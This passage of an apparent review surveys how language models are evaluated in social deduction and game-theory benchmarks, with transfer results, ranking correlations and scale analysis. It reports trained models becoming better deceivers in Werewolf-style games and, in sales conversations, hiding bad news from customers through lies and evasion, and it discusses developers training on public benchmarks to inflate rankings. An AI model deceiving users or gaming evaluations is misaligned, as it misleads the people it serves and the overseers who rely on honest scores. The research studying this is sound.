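Changing only the opponent removed more of the gain than changing only the game. When both changed, less than a quarter of the gain remained, and even that is probably an overestimate because these figures come from the favourably chosen version.

The model's skill at finding hidden players carried over to a new opponent, but its skill at deception did not. When it played for the majority, which has to find the hidden players, training added 16.7 points against Gemma, the opponent it had practised against, and 16.4 against Qwen3.8. When it played as a werewolf, spy or other hidden player, training added 22.5 points against Gemma and nothing against Qwen3.8.

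*Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models* (2026) also found that a trained model could do well on the good side against unfamiliar opponents. The model's win rate ranged from 72% against Kimi-K2.5 to 96% against Qwen3-4B, over 100 games per opponent.

We can't tell from either result how the model would do with unfamiliar teammates. He and colleagues always filled the whole team with copies of the same model. Habits that work in such a team may fail in a mixed one, as some did in the fishery.

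### What the model learned to do

The model's behaviour suggests that this risk is real. In the training games, players on the majority side cast 63% of their votes against a hidden player after imitation and 82% after training. In the held-out games, the share rose from 47% to 64%. In Werewolf, the seer more often announced what it had learned, and the villagers voted unanimously in 64% of rounds, up from 35%.

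Part of this coordination was copying. Near-copies of earlier messages rose from 19% to 43% of all speeches. In one game, the seer said it was suspicious that two players were trying to get a third, Shirley, voted out. The other villagers repeated the speech almost word for word, and so did Shirley, who referred to herself by name. All four then voted out a werewolf and won. Repeating a trusted teammate is an effective way to agree on a vote, but a werewolf who spoke first could easily exploit it.

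The hidden players changed how they lied. They accused players they knew to be innocent in 34% of their speeches, up from 22%, while other statements they knew to be false fell from 13% to 8%. An accusation is harder to disprove than a false claim about what happened.

A similar shift appeared outside the games. He and colleagues tested the model on 290 conversations in which an assistant has a reason to hide bad news, such as a faulty zip on a product it is selling. After imitation, the model lied outright in 47% of the conversations and concealed or dodged the truth in 27%. After 240 updates of reinforcement learning, it lied outright in 31% and concealed or dodged in 45%, while the share of honest answers hardly changed. Some of what the model learned therefore carried over to a very different setting, but the main effect there was to replace outright lies with evasion.

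Some of the success on held-out games came from simple habits. In Resistance, a single sabotage card makes a mission fail. The model's spies played one 98% of the time after 180 updates but only 60% of the time after 240, and their wins fell from 52 to 27 out of 60. In Chameleon, a hidden player who is caught can still win by naming the secret word. The model's success rate at this fell from 92% to 37% over the same period. In one game it said it needed to eat some cheese, then guessed its own clue.

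Over those last 60 updates, the win rate rose from 81.1% to 85.6% on the training games but fell from 54.4% to 44.7% on the held-out games. Anyone who looked only at the training games would have concluded that the model was still improving.

### When anyone can train on the test

Most social-game benchmarks use public games, so a developer can deliberately train a model on them, as He and colleagues did for research. This could badly distort a ranking. In their study, the tiny Qwen3-1.7B won 80.8% of the training games after training, 16 points more than GPT-5-mini. On the held-out games it won 36.7%, 19 points less than GPT-5-mini. A benchmark made up of only the three training games would therefore wrongly rank Qwen3-1.7B above GPT-5-mini.

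A broader set of games reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. On 17 SocialGym games, the trained 1.7B model was rated 1056, close to GPT-4o's 1066. However, the 17 included the three games it had trained on, and much of its improvement came from hidden-role games.

This kind of training would make results especially misleading in a graded series. A model trained on Werewolf could do well at the top level and badly at group dilemmas, and one trained on the prisoner's dilemma could show the reverse. Either pattern would look like a missing ability but might only reflect which games the model was trained on. A developer could cause this unintentionally by training a model on a collection of games to improve its reasoning, without ever looking at the benchmark.

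Benchmark designers can keep at least one game per level private and report its score beside the public one. A large gap would suggest that the public score reflects practice. The private games should have different rules as well as different wording, because the Concordia finalists show that agents can look equally good across new versions of familiar settings and still differ when they meet new partners. Some opponents and teammates should also be private, because the gains in deception disappeared with a new opponent.

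Private games also become less reliable as tests with repeated use. Developers who can submit many versions and see each score can choose the version that happens to do best, even without seeing the games. The main run's 54.4% shows how much such a choice can inflate a score. The Concordia organisers limited this by allowing repeated attempts only on public scenes. A benchmark that runs for years would have to replace its private games from time to time and publish the old ones.

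### Testing whether lower levels help with higher ones

None of these results shows that skills learned at a lower level help at a higher one. Werewolf and Resistance both involve secret teams, discussion and voting, so transfer between them is transfer within a level. In the other direction, He and colleagues found that training on hidden-role games produced no significant change in performance on matrix games such as the prisoner's dilemma. This fits the modest correlation between the two families in He, Zhou and Sap's SocialGym results. They also cite work by Wenyue Hua and colleagues, who trained a model separately on six kinds of negotiation and coordination and found that training on one kind helped most with others of similar structure.

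Madmoun and Lahlou (2025), in *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents*, came closest to testing the upward direction. Their groups of four different models played a two-player prisoner's dilemma, then a four-player one, then a short public goods game and finally a ten-round public goods game with punishment. After each stage, Claude Opus 4.1 used the records to write a lesson that appeared in the agents' later prompts. The table shows the average payoff in the final game, with about 30 groups per condition.

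| What came before the final game | Average payoff |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 211.7 |
| The short public goods game only | 199.0 |
| All three earlier games in random order | 182.0 |
| All three earlier games in order of difficulty | 153.6 |
| The same ordered games, with neutral advice instead of lessons | 251.1 |

The full series lowered payoffs by 27%. Agents had learned from the short dilemmas that others would betray them, so they defected from the start in a longer game where cooperation could have earned them more. However, the group in the last row earned 39 points more than the first group, which is puzzling. If only the written advice carried over between games, the two groups differed only in that the last one had read some generic sentences, such as a reminder to consider its options carefully. Some of the harm from the lessons may therefore reflect how sensitive these models are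 to any added text. The agents' parameters also never changed, so the experiment shows the effect of reading about easier games, which may differ from the effect of training on them.

A proper test would train four copies of one model for the same number of updates. One copy would practise two-player games, another group dilemmas and a third hidden-role games. The fourth would practise puzzles with no other players, using the same prompt format and messages of similar length. All four would then play held-out games at every level, with unfamiliar opponents and teammates.

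The important comparison is with the puzzle-trained copy. If practice in two-player games raises the Werewolf score by 5 points and puzzles do the same, the model has probably learned to follow instructions or reason more carefully, and has gained no social skill from the lower level. If two-player practice helps more than puzzles, and group dilemmas help more still, that supports the claim that each level prepares the model for the next. The copy trained on hidden-role games shows how much improvement is possible.

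In two-player games, the reward should be the agent's own points, not whether it finished ahead of its partner. Some training partners should return cooperation, because otherwise the agent would be right to learn to defect.

The test would also need many runs. In the ten runs by He and colleagues, final scores on held-out games had a standard deviation of 3.3 points. The difference between two single runs would have a standard error of about 4.7 points, too large to detect a 5-point effect. With ten runs for each kind of training, the standard error would fall to about 1.5 points. The researchers should fix the number of updates in advance or choose it using a separate set of games, so that the held-out games don't influence which version they report.

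## Do the four levels form a scale?

Most of these experiments were not designed to fit together. They change different features of the games, use different opponents and reward different behaviour.

| Study | What it varies | Opponents | What earns a high score | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Akata and colleagues | Payoffs, over ten rounds | Models, programs, people | The model's own points | GPT-4 served its own interest well but did not take turns |
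| Piatti and colleagues | Setting of a shared resource | Copies of the same model | Months the resource lasts | Most models soon exhausted it |
| Backmann and colleagues | The story around two games | Programs with one fixed move | Cooperation | Moral stories raised cooperation |
| He and colleagues (SocialGym) | 22 games in five families | Other models | Finishing ahead of others | Families rank models differently |
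| Xie and colleagues (M3-Bench) | 24 games in four levels | Other models and programs | A different mix of measures in each game | Scores fall, but not at every level |
| Shoresh and colleagues | Five games, two to five players | Other models | Finishing ahead of others | One rating explains only part of the results |

Putting these studies in order would not make them a graded series, because differences in opponents or scoring could explain why a model did well in one and badly in the next. Xie and colleagues use the same models, prompt template and pool of opponents at all four levels, so theirs is the only order in the table that we can check.

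Calling the games "levels" can be a claim about difficulty (agents score lower on later levels), dependence (agents need the earlier abilities to do well later) or distinctness (each level measures something the others do not). Difficulty is the easiest to show, but it doesn't prove either of the others, because a designer could make games steadily harder just by writing longer rules, without requiring any new social ability.

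### What a cumulative scale looks like

In a cumulative scale, passing a harder test implies passing all the easier ones. Suppose five agents take one test at each level.

| Agent | One-shot | Repeated | Group | Hidden roles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | pass | fail | fail | fail |
| B | pass | pass | fail | fail |
| C | pass | pass | pass | fail |
| D | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| E | fail | pass | fail | pass |

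Agents A to D fit the scale, so we can work out which tests each one passed from how many it passed. Agent E passed two tests, like B, but does not fit the scale because it passed the hardest test and failed the easiest. If many agents were like E, we could infer little from a total score about what an agent can do.

Results can also fit a scale well when the tests are unrelated. Suppose 95% of agents pass an easy test, 10% pass a hard one, and the two results are independent. Only 0.5% of agents (10% of 5%) will pass the hard test and fail the easy one, so 99.5% will fit the scale. Researchers therefore have to compare the observed fit with the fit expected from unrelated tests.

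Developmental psychologists have tested an order of this kind. In 2004 Henry Wellman and David Liu published a five-task theory-of-mind scale for young children. From easiest to hardest, the tasks test whether a child understands that people can want different things, that they can believe different things, that someone who has not seen a thing may not know about it, that someone can hold a false belief, and that a person can feel one emotion and show another.

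Other researchers later tested the order using a German translation of the tasks. *Skalierung von “Theory of Mind“-Aufgaben* reports the same progression in a new group of 107 children aged three to five. The children did better and fitted the scale more closely when the tasks came in order of difficulty than when the order was arbitrary.

Real children make slips, so researchers often use a more forgiving model alongside the strict pass-fail pattern. *Preschool Children Fail Primate Prosocial Game Because of Attentional Task Demands* used one, the Rasch model, to check the order of four of these tasks in its own sample. It gives each child an ability and each task a difficulty, and then

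P(pass) = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty)).

A child whose ability equals a task's difficulty passes it half the time, and a child one unit above that passes it 73% of the time. The formula has the same form as the Elo rating formula, with a task in place of the opponent.

The order does not hold for everyone. Peterson, Wellman and Slaughter, in *The Mind Behind the Message*, tested 184 children aged three to twelve, some of them deaf or with autism or Asperger syndrome. Understanding sarcasm formed a reliable sixth step in every group. But earlier work had found that children with autism pass the original tasks in a different sequence, and *Same or different?* also reports that their pattern of answers differs from other children's. An order found in one population may not hold in another, and language models learn very differently from any child, so their order has to come from tests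 on models.

### How hard each level is

Xie and colleagues report the average behaviour score of each of their eleven models at each level, along with an LLM judge's scores for the models' stated rationales and messages. The first three rows of the table below average these scores over the eleven models, and the last row gives the human players' behaviour scores.

| | One-shot | Repeated | Group | Incomplete information |
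|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | 89.0 | 85.5 | 85.4 | 79.5 |
| Stated rationales | 89.1 | 86.1 | 85.5 | 83.0 |
| Messages | 83.4 | 79.9 | 80.4 | 73.0 |
| Behaviour, human players | 86.3 | 82.2 | 82.8 | 80.7 |

All eleven models behave best at the one-shot level and worst at the incomplete-information level. The two middle levels are about equally difficult. Six models score higher in repeated games and five in group games, and the averages differ by 0.2 points. Xie and colleagues report a standard error of just under one point for their behavioural rates, so the four levels have at most three degrees of difficulty.

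The last step also lowers scores more for models than for people. From the first, one-shot level to the fourth, the models lose 9.5 points on average and the human players 5.6. The humans score below every model except Mistral Large 3 at the first level, but above six of the eleven at the fourth.

Even the clear drops between levels need careful interpretation, because each level is scored differently. In the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, half of the behaviour score comes from how often the agent cooperates and how often both players do, so an agent that follows the prompt and maximises its own payoff scores zero on that half. In the sealed-bid auction at the fourth level, a quarter of the score rises as the bid falls. The textbook bid of three quarters of the item's value earns 25 out of 100 on that measure, while a bid of zero earns 100. With full marks on everything else, a textbook bidder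 would score about 81. Different measures could therefore widen or close the gap between two levels.

Scores for individual games also overlap between levels. Xie and colleagues report scores for three of the six games at each level. The models average 83.2 in the gift-exchange game, a repeated game in which an employer sets a wage and a worker chooses how hard to work. They score higher in all three reported group games (84.0, 87.3 and 89.0), which belong to the next level.

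### Whether later levels need the earlier ones

A passing mark turns the published averages into a rough pass-fail test. The table shows how many of the eleven models reach each mark, and which models pass a later level after failing an earlier one.

| Passing mark | One-shot | Repeated | Group | Incomplete information | Out of order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 11 | 10 | 10 | 5 | none |
| 85 | 10 | 8 | 6 | 2 | none |
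| 86 | 10 | 6 | 5 | 1 | Gemini 3 Deep Think |
| 87 | 9 | 3 | 4 | 0 | Gemini 3 Pro |

At a pass mark of 85, the pattern is perfectly cumulative. If passes at the four levels were unrelated, eleven models would produce such a pattern only about one time in 220. Raising the mark by one point breaks the pattern, but both exceptions in the table involve the repeated and group levels, which are equally hard.

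So the levels are related, but this may not be because the higher levels depend on skills from the lower ones. A model that reads rules carefully and follows instructions well will tend to score higher on every level. If the levels also differ in difficulty, the same pattern appears even if nothing learned in a prisoner's dilemma helps in Werewolf. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to train models on one level and test them on the others, which nobody has yet done in full.

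### Whether each level measures something different

The models' rankings change very little from level to level. They should change more if each level required a new ability that only some models had. The table gives Spearman's rank correlations between levels, calculated from the same behaviour scores.

| | Repeated | Group | Incomplete information |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-shot | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.84 |
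| Repeated | | 0.96 | 0.92 |
| Group | | | 0.98 |

For the first and last levels, the squared differences in rank add up to 35, so the correlation is

1 − (6 × 35) / (11 × 120) = 0.84.

The results give some support to the order of the levels. Correlations are highest between neighbouring levels and lowest between the first and last, as we would expect if each level tested what the previous one did and added something. However, much of the decline comes from one model, DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, which ranks third, fifth, sixth and seventh at successive levels. Leaving it out raises the lowest correlation from 0.84 to 0.93.

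Adding incomplete information at the fourth level barely changes the ranking from the group games, as only two pairs of neighbouring models swap places. The fourth level does show how far the weaker models fall. The gap between the best and worst model grows from 11 points at the first level to 16 at the fourth.

With only eleven models, an approximate 95% interval around 0.84 runs from about 0.5 to 0.96. Even this interval assumes the models are independent, but the two Gemini entries are the same underlying model in two settings.

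The pattern is different for individual games. Werewolf and Kuhn poker both belong to the fourth level, but their rankings have a correlation of only 0.06. Kimi-K2 Thinking is third in Werewolf and last in poker, and Grok 4.1 is eighth in Werewolf and third in poker. The poker ranking is much closer to the ranking in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, two levels down, with a correlation of 0.82. This may be because poker and the prisoner's dilemma both reward careful calculation against one opponent, while Werewolf depends on group discussion.

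Results from two games at one level can differ this much even though the level averages agree, because averaging six games cancels much of what is peculiar to each and leaves mostly what helps a model in all of them. The level averages therefore reflect a model's general quality more than the ability each level is named after.

### Why SocialGym gives a lower correlation

In SocialGym, ratings for matrix games and hidden-role games have a correlation of only 0.44, about half of what M3-Bench gives for its first and last levels. Random error explains little of the difference, because correcting for the reliability of the two sets of ratings gives only

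0.44 / √(0.89 × 0.94) = 0.48.

The difference in scoring is a more likely cause. M3-Bench includes a measure of how much agents earn, or something close to it, in the score for all twelve games of its first two levels, and its prisoner's dilemma also rewards cooperation. SocialGym scores agents on who finishes ahead, which favours those that always defect, so the two benchmarks could rank agents in opposite orders from the same recorded games.

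SocialGym's matrix games also leave less room for skill than its hidden-role games. SocialGym includes a scripted player that picks its moves at random. The median model is rated 205 points above this player in hidden-role games but only 10 points above it in matrix games. Two of the matrix games are rock-paper-scissors and the Minority Game, in which players try to choose the less popular option. Random play is an equilibrium in both, so no strategy can beat it by much.

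The choice of models also matters, and it could raise or lower the correlations. SocialGym's models range from tiny ones to GPT-5-mini, while M3-Bench uses large models, nearly all released within a few months of each other. A wide range normally raises correlations, because the strongest models do well at everything and the weakest do badly at everything, so SocialGym should have had the higher figure. But very small models may follow simple fixed habits that happen to win a matrix game, as Gemma3-4B's second place there suggests, and such habits would lower the correlation.

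The two explanations could be separated without new games, by rescoring the recorded moves from SocialGym's prisoner's dilemma with M3-Bench's measures, most of which can be calculated from those moves. If the correlation with hidden-role play rose towards 0.84, the scoring would explain the difference. If it stayed near 0.44, the next step would be to run both benchmarks on the same set of models.

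### The combinations that four levels leave out

The typical games of the four levels differ in whether they have one round or many, two players or a group, and public or hidden roles. These three features allow eight combinations.

| Rounds | Players | Roles | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | Two | Public | One-shot |
| Many | Two | Public | Repeated |
| Many | Group | Public | Group |
| Many | Group | Hidden | Incomplete information |
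| One | Group | Public | none |
| One | Two | Hidden | none |
| One | Group | Hidden | none |
| Many | Two | Hidden | none |

(The actual games are less tidy. Kuhn poker has two players, and three of the six repeated games already hide something, such as how hard the worker tried.)

Each step along the series changes one feature, so the series measures the effect of each feature in only one setting. Suppose a model scores 85 in repeated group games with public roles and 80 when the roles are hidden. Hidden roles might lower its score by 5 points in any game. Or they might have no effect with one partner and lower the score only in a group, because the model loses track of who said what. Both explanations fit the results at all four levels, but they require different remedies.

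Eight combinations are enough to estimate eight unknowns: a baseline, three separate effects, three effects of paired features and one effect of all three together. Four combinations are enough to estimate only the baseline and the three separate effects, so the analysis has to assume that the features never interact.

SocialGym is a larger collection, but its 22 games also cover only four of the eight combinations. Six are repeated two-player games with public roles, ten are longer group games with public roles, four are longer hidden-role games, and two are single-round hidden-role games. Five of its eight games with five or six players have hidden roles. If models rank differently in those larger games, we cannot tell whether group size or hidden roles caused the difference.

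A full test would use one game that works in all eight combinations, such as a shared-pot game. Each player has 10 tokens and may contribute any number of them to the pot. Each of the other players has a one-in-four chance of being a saboteur, who earns more when the pot is small. In the public version everyone knows who the saboteurs are, and in the hidden version only the saboteurs know. The game has two or five players and lasts one or ten rounds.

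Changing the group size also changes the payoffs. With a multiplier of 1.6, each token returns 0.32 to its giver among five players but 0.80 between two, so the giver loses much less in the smaller group. Keeping the return at 0.32 for two players would require a multiplier of 0.64, which would shrink the pot. A return of 0.60 works for both sizes, with multipliers of 1.2 for two players and 3 for five, but the larger group then gains more from each token. Since no version can hold both the giver's loss and the group's gain constant, an evaluator should run the game once with a fixed multiplier and once with a fixed return, and see whether the conclusion changes.

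Programmed partners would solve the problem of units. If the evaluator knows how the partners play, they can calculate the most that a player with the agent's information could expect to earn in each combination, and score the agent's earnings as a percentage of that maximum. A score of 80% would then mean the same thing in all eight combinations.

The effect of hidden roles in general is the average of the four differences between hidden and public versions. Whether group size changes that effect is a difference between differences:

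(hidden − public, in groups) − (hidden − public, with two players).

This quantity is harder to measure. If scores vary from game to game with a standard deviation of 30 points, playing 200 games in each of the eight combinations, or 1,600 per model, gives a standard error of 1.5 points for the general effect and 3 points for the difference. Running each combination with and without conversation would double the number of combinations to sixteen. Xie and colleagues already run most of their games both silently and with messages, so conversation is one feature they vary across levels.

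### Dividing by component

Another approach is to look at what an agent does well or badly in any game. The scores for rationales and messages in M3-Bench suggest that this can separate models better than levels do. At the fourth level, DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale scores 94.0 for its rationales and 58.0 for its messages, GPT-5 pro scores 92.0 and 66.8, and Claude Opus 4.5 scores 84.7 and 86.8. Across the eleven models, the two rankings have a correlation of −0.11. Xie and colleagues call this pattern "overthink-undercommunicate". The pattern depends on what the judge counts as a good message, but a developer could act on it more easily than on a low score for level four.

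*Communicate-Predict-Act*, by Shoresh and colleagues, takes this approach much further. Eight models, from Mistral Small 24B to GPT-5, played 928 matches across five games. Depending on the game, players had to divide the gains of a coalition, agree on an option when everyone preferred a different one, share a limited resource, fight to be the last one standing, or name the highest number that nobody else named. Each game had versions for two, three, four and five players. In every round the agents talked in pairs, privately predicted each other player's move, and then chose their own.

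The predictions and conversations made it possible to measure seven components:

- theory of mind, here the accuracy of an agent's predictions
- transparency, or how well others predict the agent
- influence on other players' reasoning and moves
- amenability, or how much others influence the agent
- assertiveness, or how much its moves cost the others
- planning
- learning from earlier rounds

An LLM judge rated influence, amenability, planning and learning from 0 to 3, and the researchers calculated the others from predictions and moves.

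Shoresh and colleagues then tried to predict which of two players had done better. They report AUC, the probability that a method rates the first player's chance of winning higher in a randomly chosen comparison that player won than in a randomly chosen one they lost. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1.

| What the method knows | AUC |
|---|---|
| One rating for each model | 0.67 |
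| One rating, adjusted for each game | 0.69 |
| Seven components, with the same weights in every game | 0.75 |
| Seven components, with separate weights for each game | 0.82 |
| The same, plus which model is playing | 0.84 |

A single rating does carry information. GPT-5 leads with 1603 and Mistral is last with 1420, but Mistral came out ahead in about a quarter of the comparisons between them. GPT-5 was only fourth at agreeing on an option, and GPT-OSS 20B, fifth overall, was second at naming the highest unique number. Shoresh and colleagues also inferred up to seven hidden skills for each model from the data, and the AUC stayed at or below 0.70. The measured components did better, even though the researchers tested them on models left out of the fitting of the weights.

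Influence and transparency had the largest weights, followed by learning and assertiveness. Amenability counted against a player. Planning and theory of mind mattered least, which is surprising for games that seem to be about anticipating other people. Removing communication greatly reduced the differences between models.

These components are measured after a game has been played, so the AUC of 0.82 does not measure how well they forecast results. The judge rated influence by reading the later reasoning and decisions, and a player may look influential because their plan is working. Assertiveness is sometimes almost the same as the result. In the resource game, it is the share of the available stock that a player takes, and players earn what they take. A model with separate weights for each game can use this overlap, which may account for part of the rise from 0.75 to 0.82.

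The judge's ratings are also rough. A second judge gave the same rating in 54% of 25,847 cases and came within one point in 81%. Two judges picking at random from the four ratings would agree exactly 25% of the time and come within one point 62.5% of the time.

A small weight also doesn't make theory of mind useless. If all eight models predicted about equally well, prediction could be essential to play and still not explain why some models won more than others. The five games also have no secret teams, and SocialGym's hidden-role ratings had a strong positive correlation with scores on theory-of-mind tests.

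An agent's profile is also only partly stable. The profile, made up of the seven measures and the game result, had an average correlation of 0.27 with the same agent's profile in other games, compared with −0.05 between different agents in the same game. Profiles were much more stable when the researchers changed the story around each game, with a correlation that averaged 0.80 over all games. A component score must therefore draw on many games before it describes a model and not just one match.

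A stricter test would measure the components in half of the games and use them to predict results in the other half. The same method could check the levels within a graded series. If M3-Bench's levels worked as intended, learning from earlier rounds would begin to matter at the repeated level, and theory of mind would matter most at the fourth.
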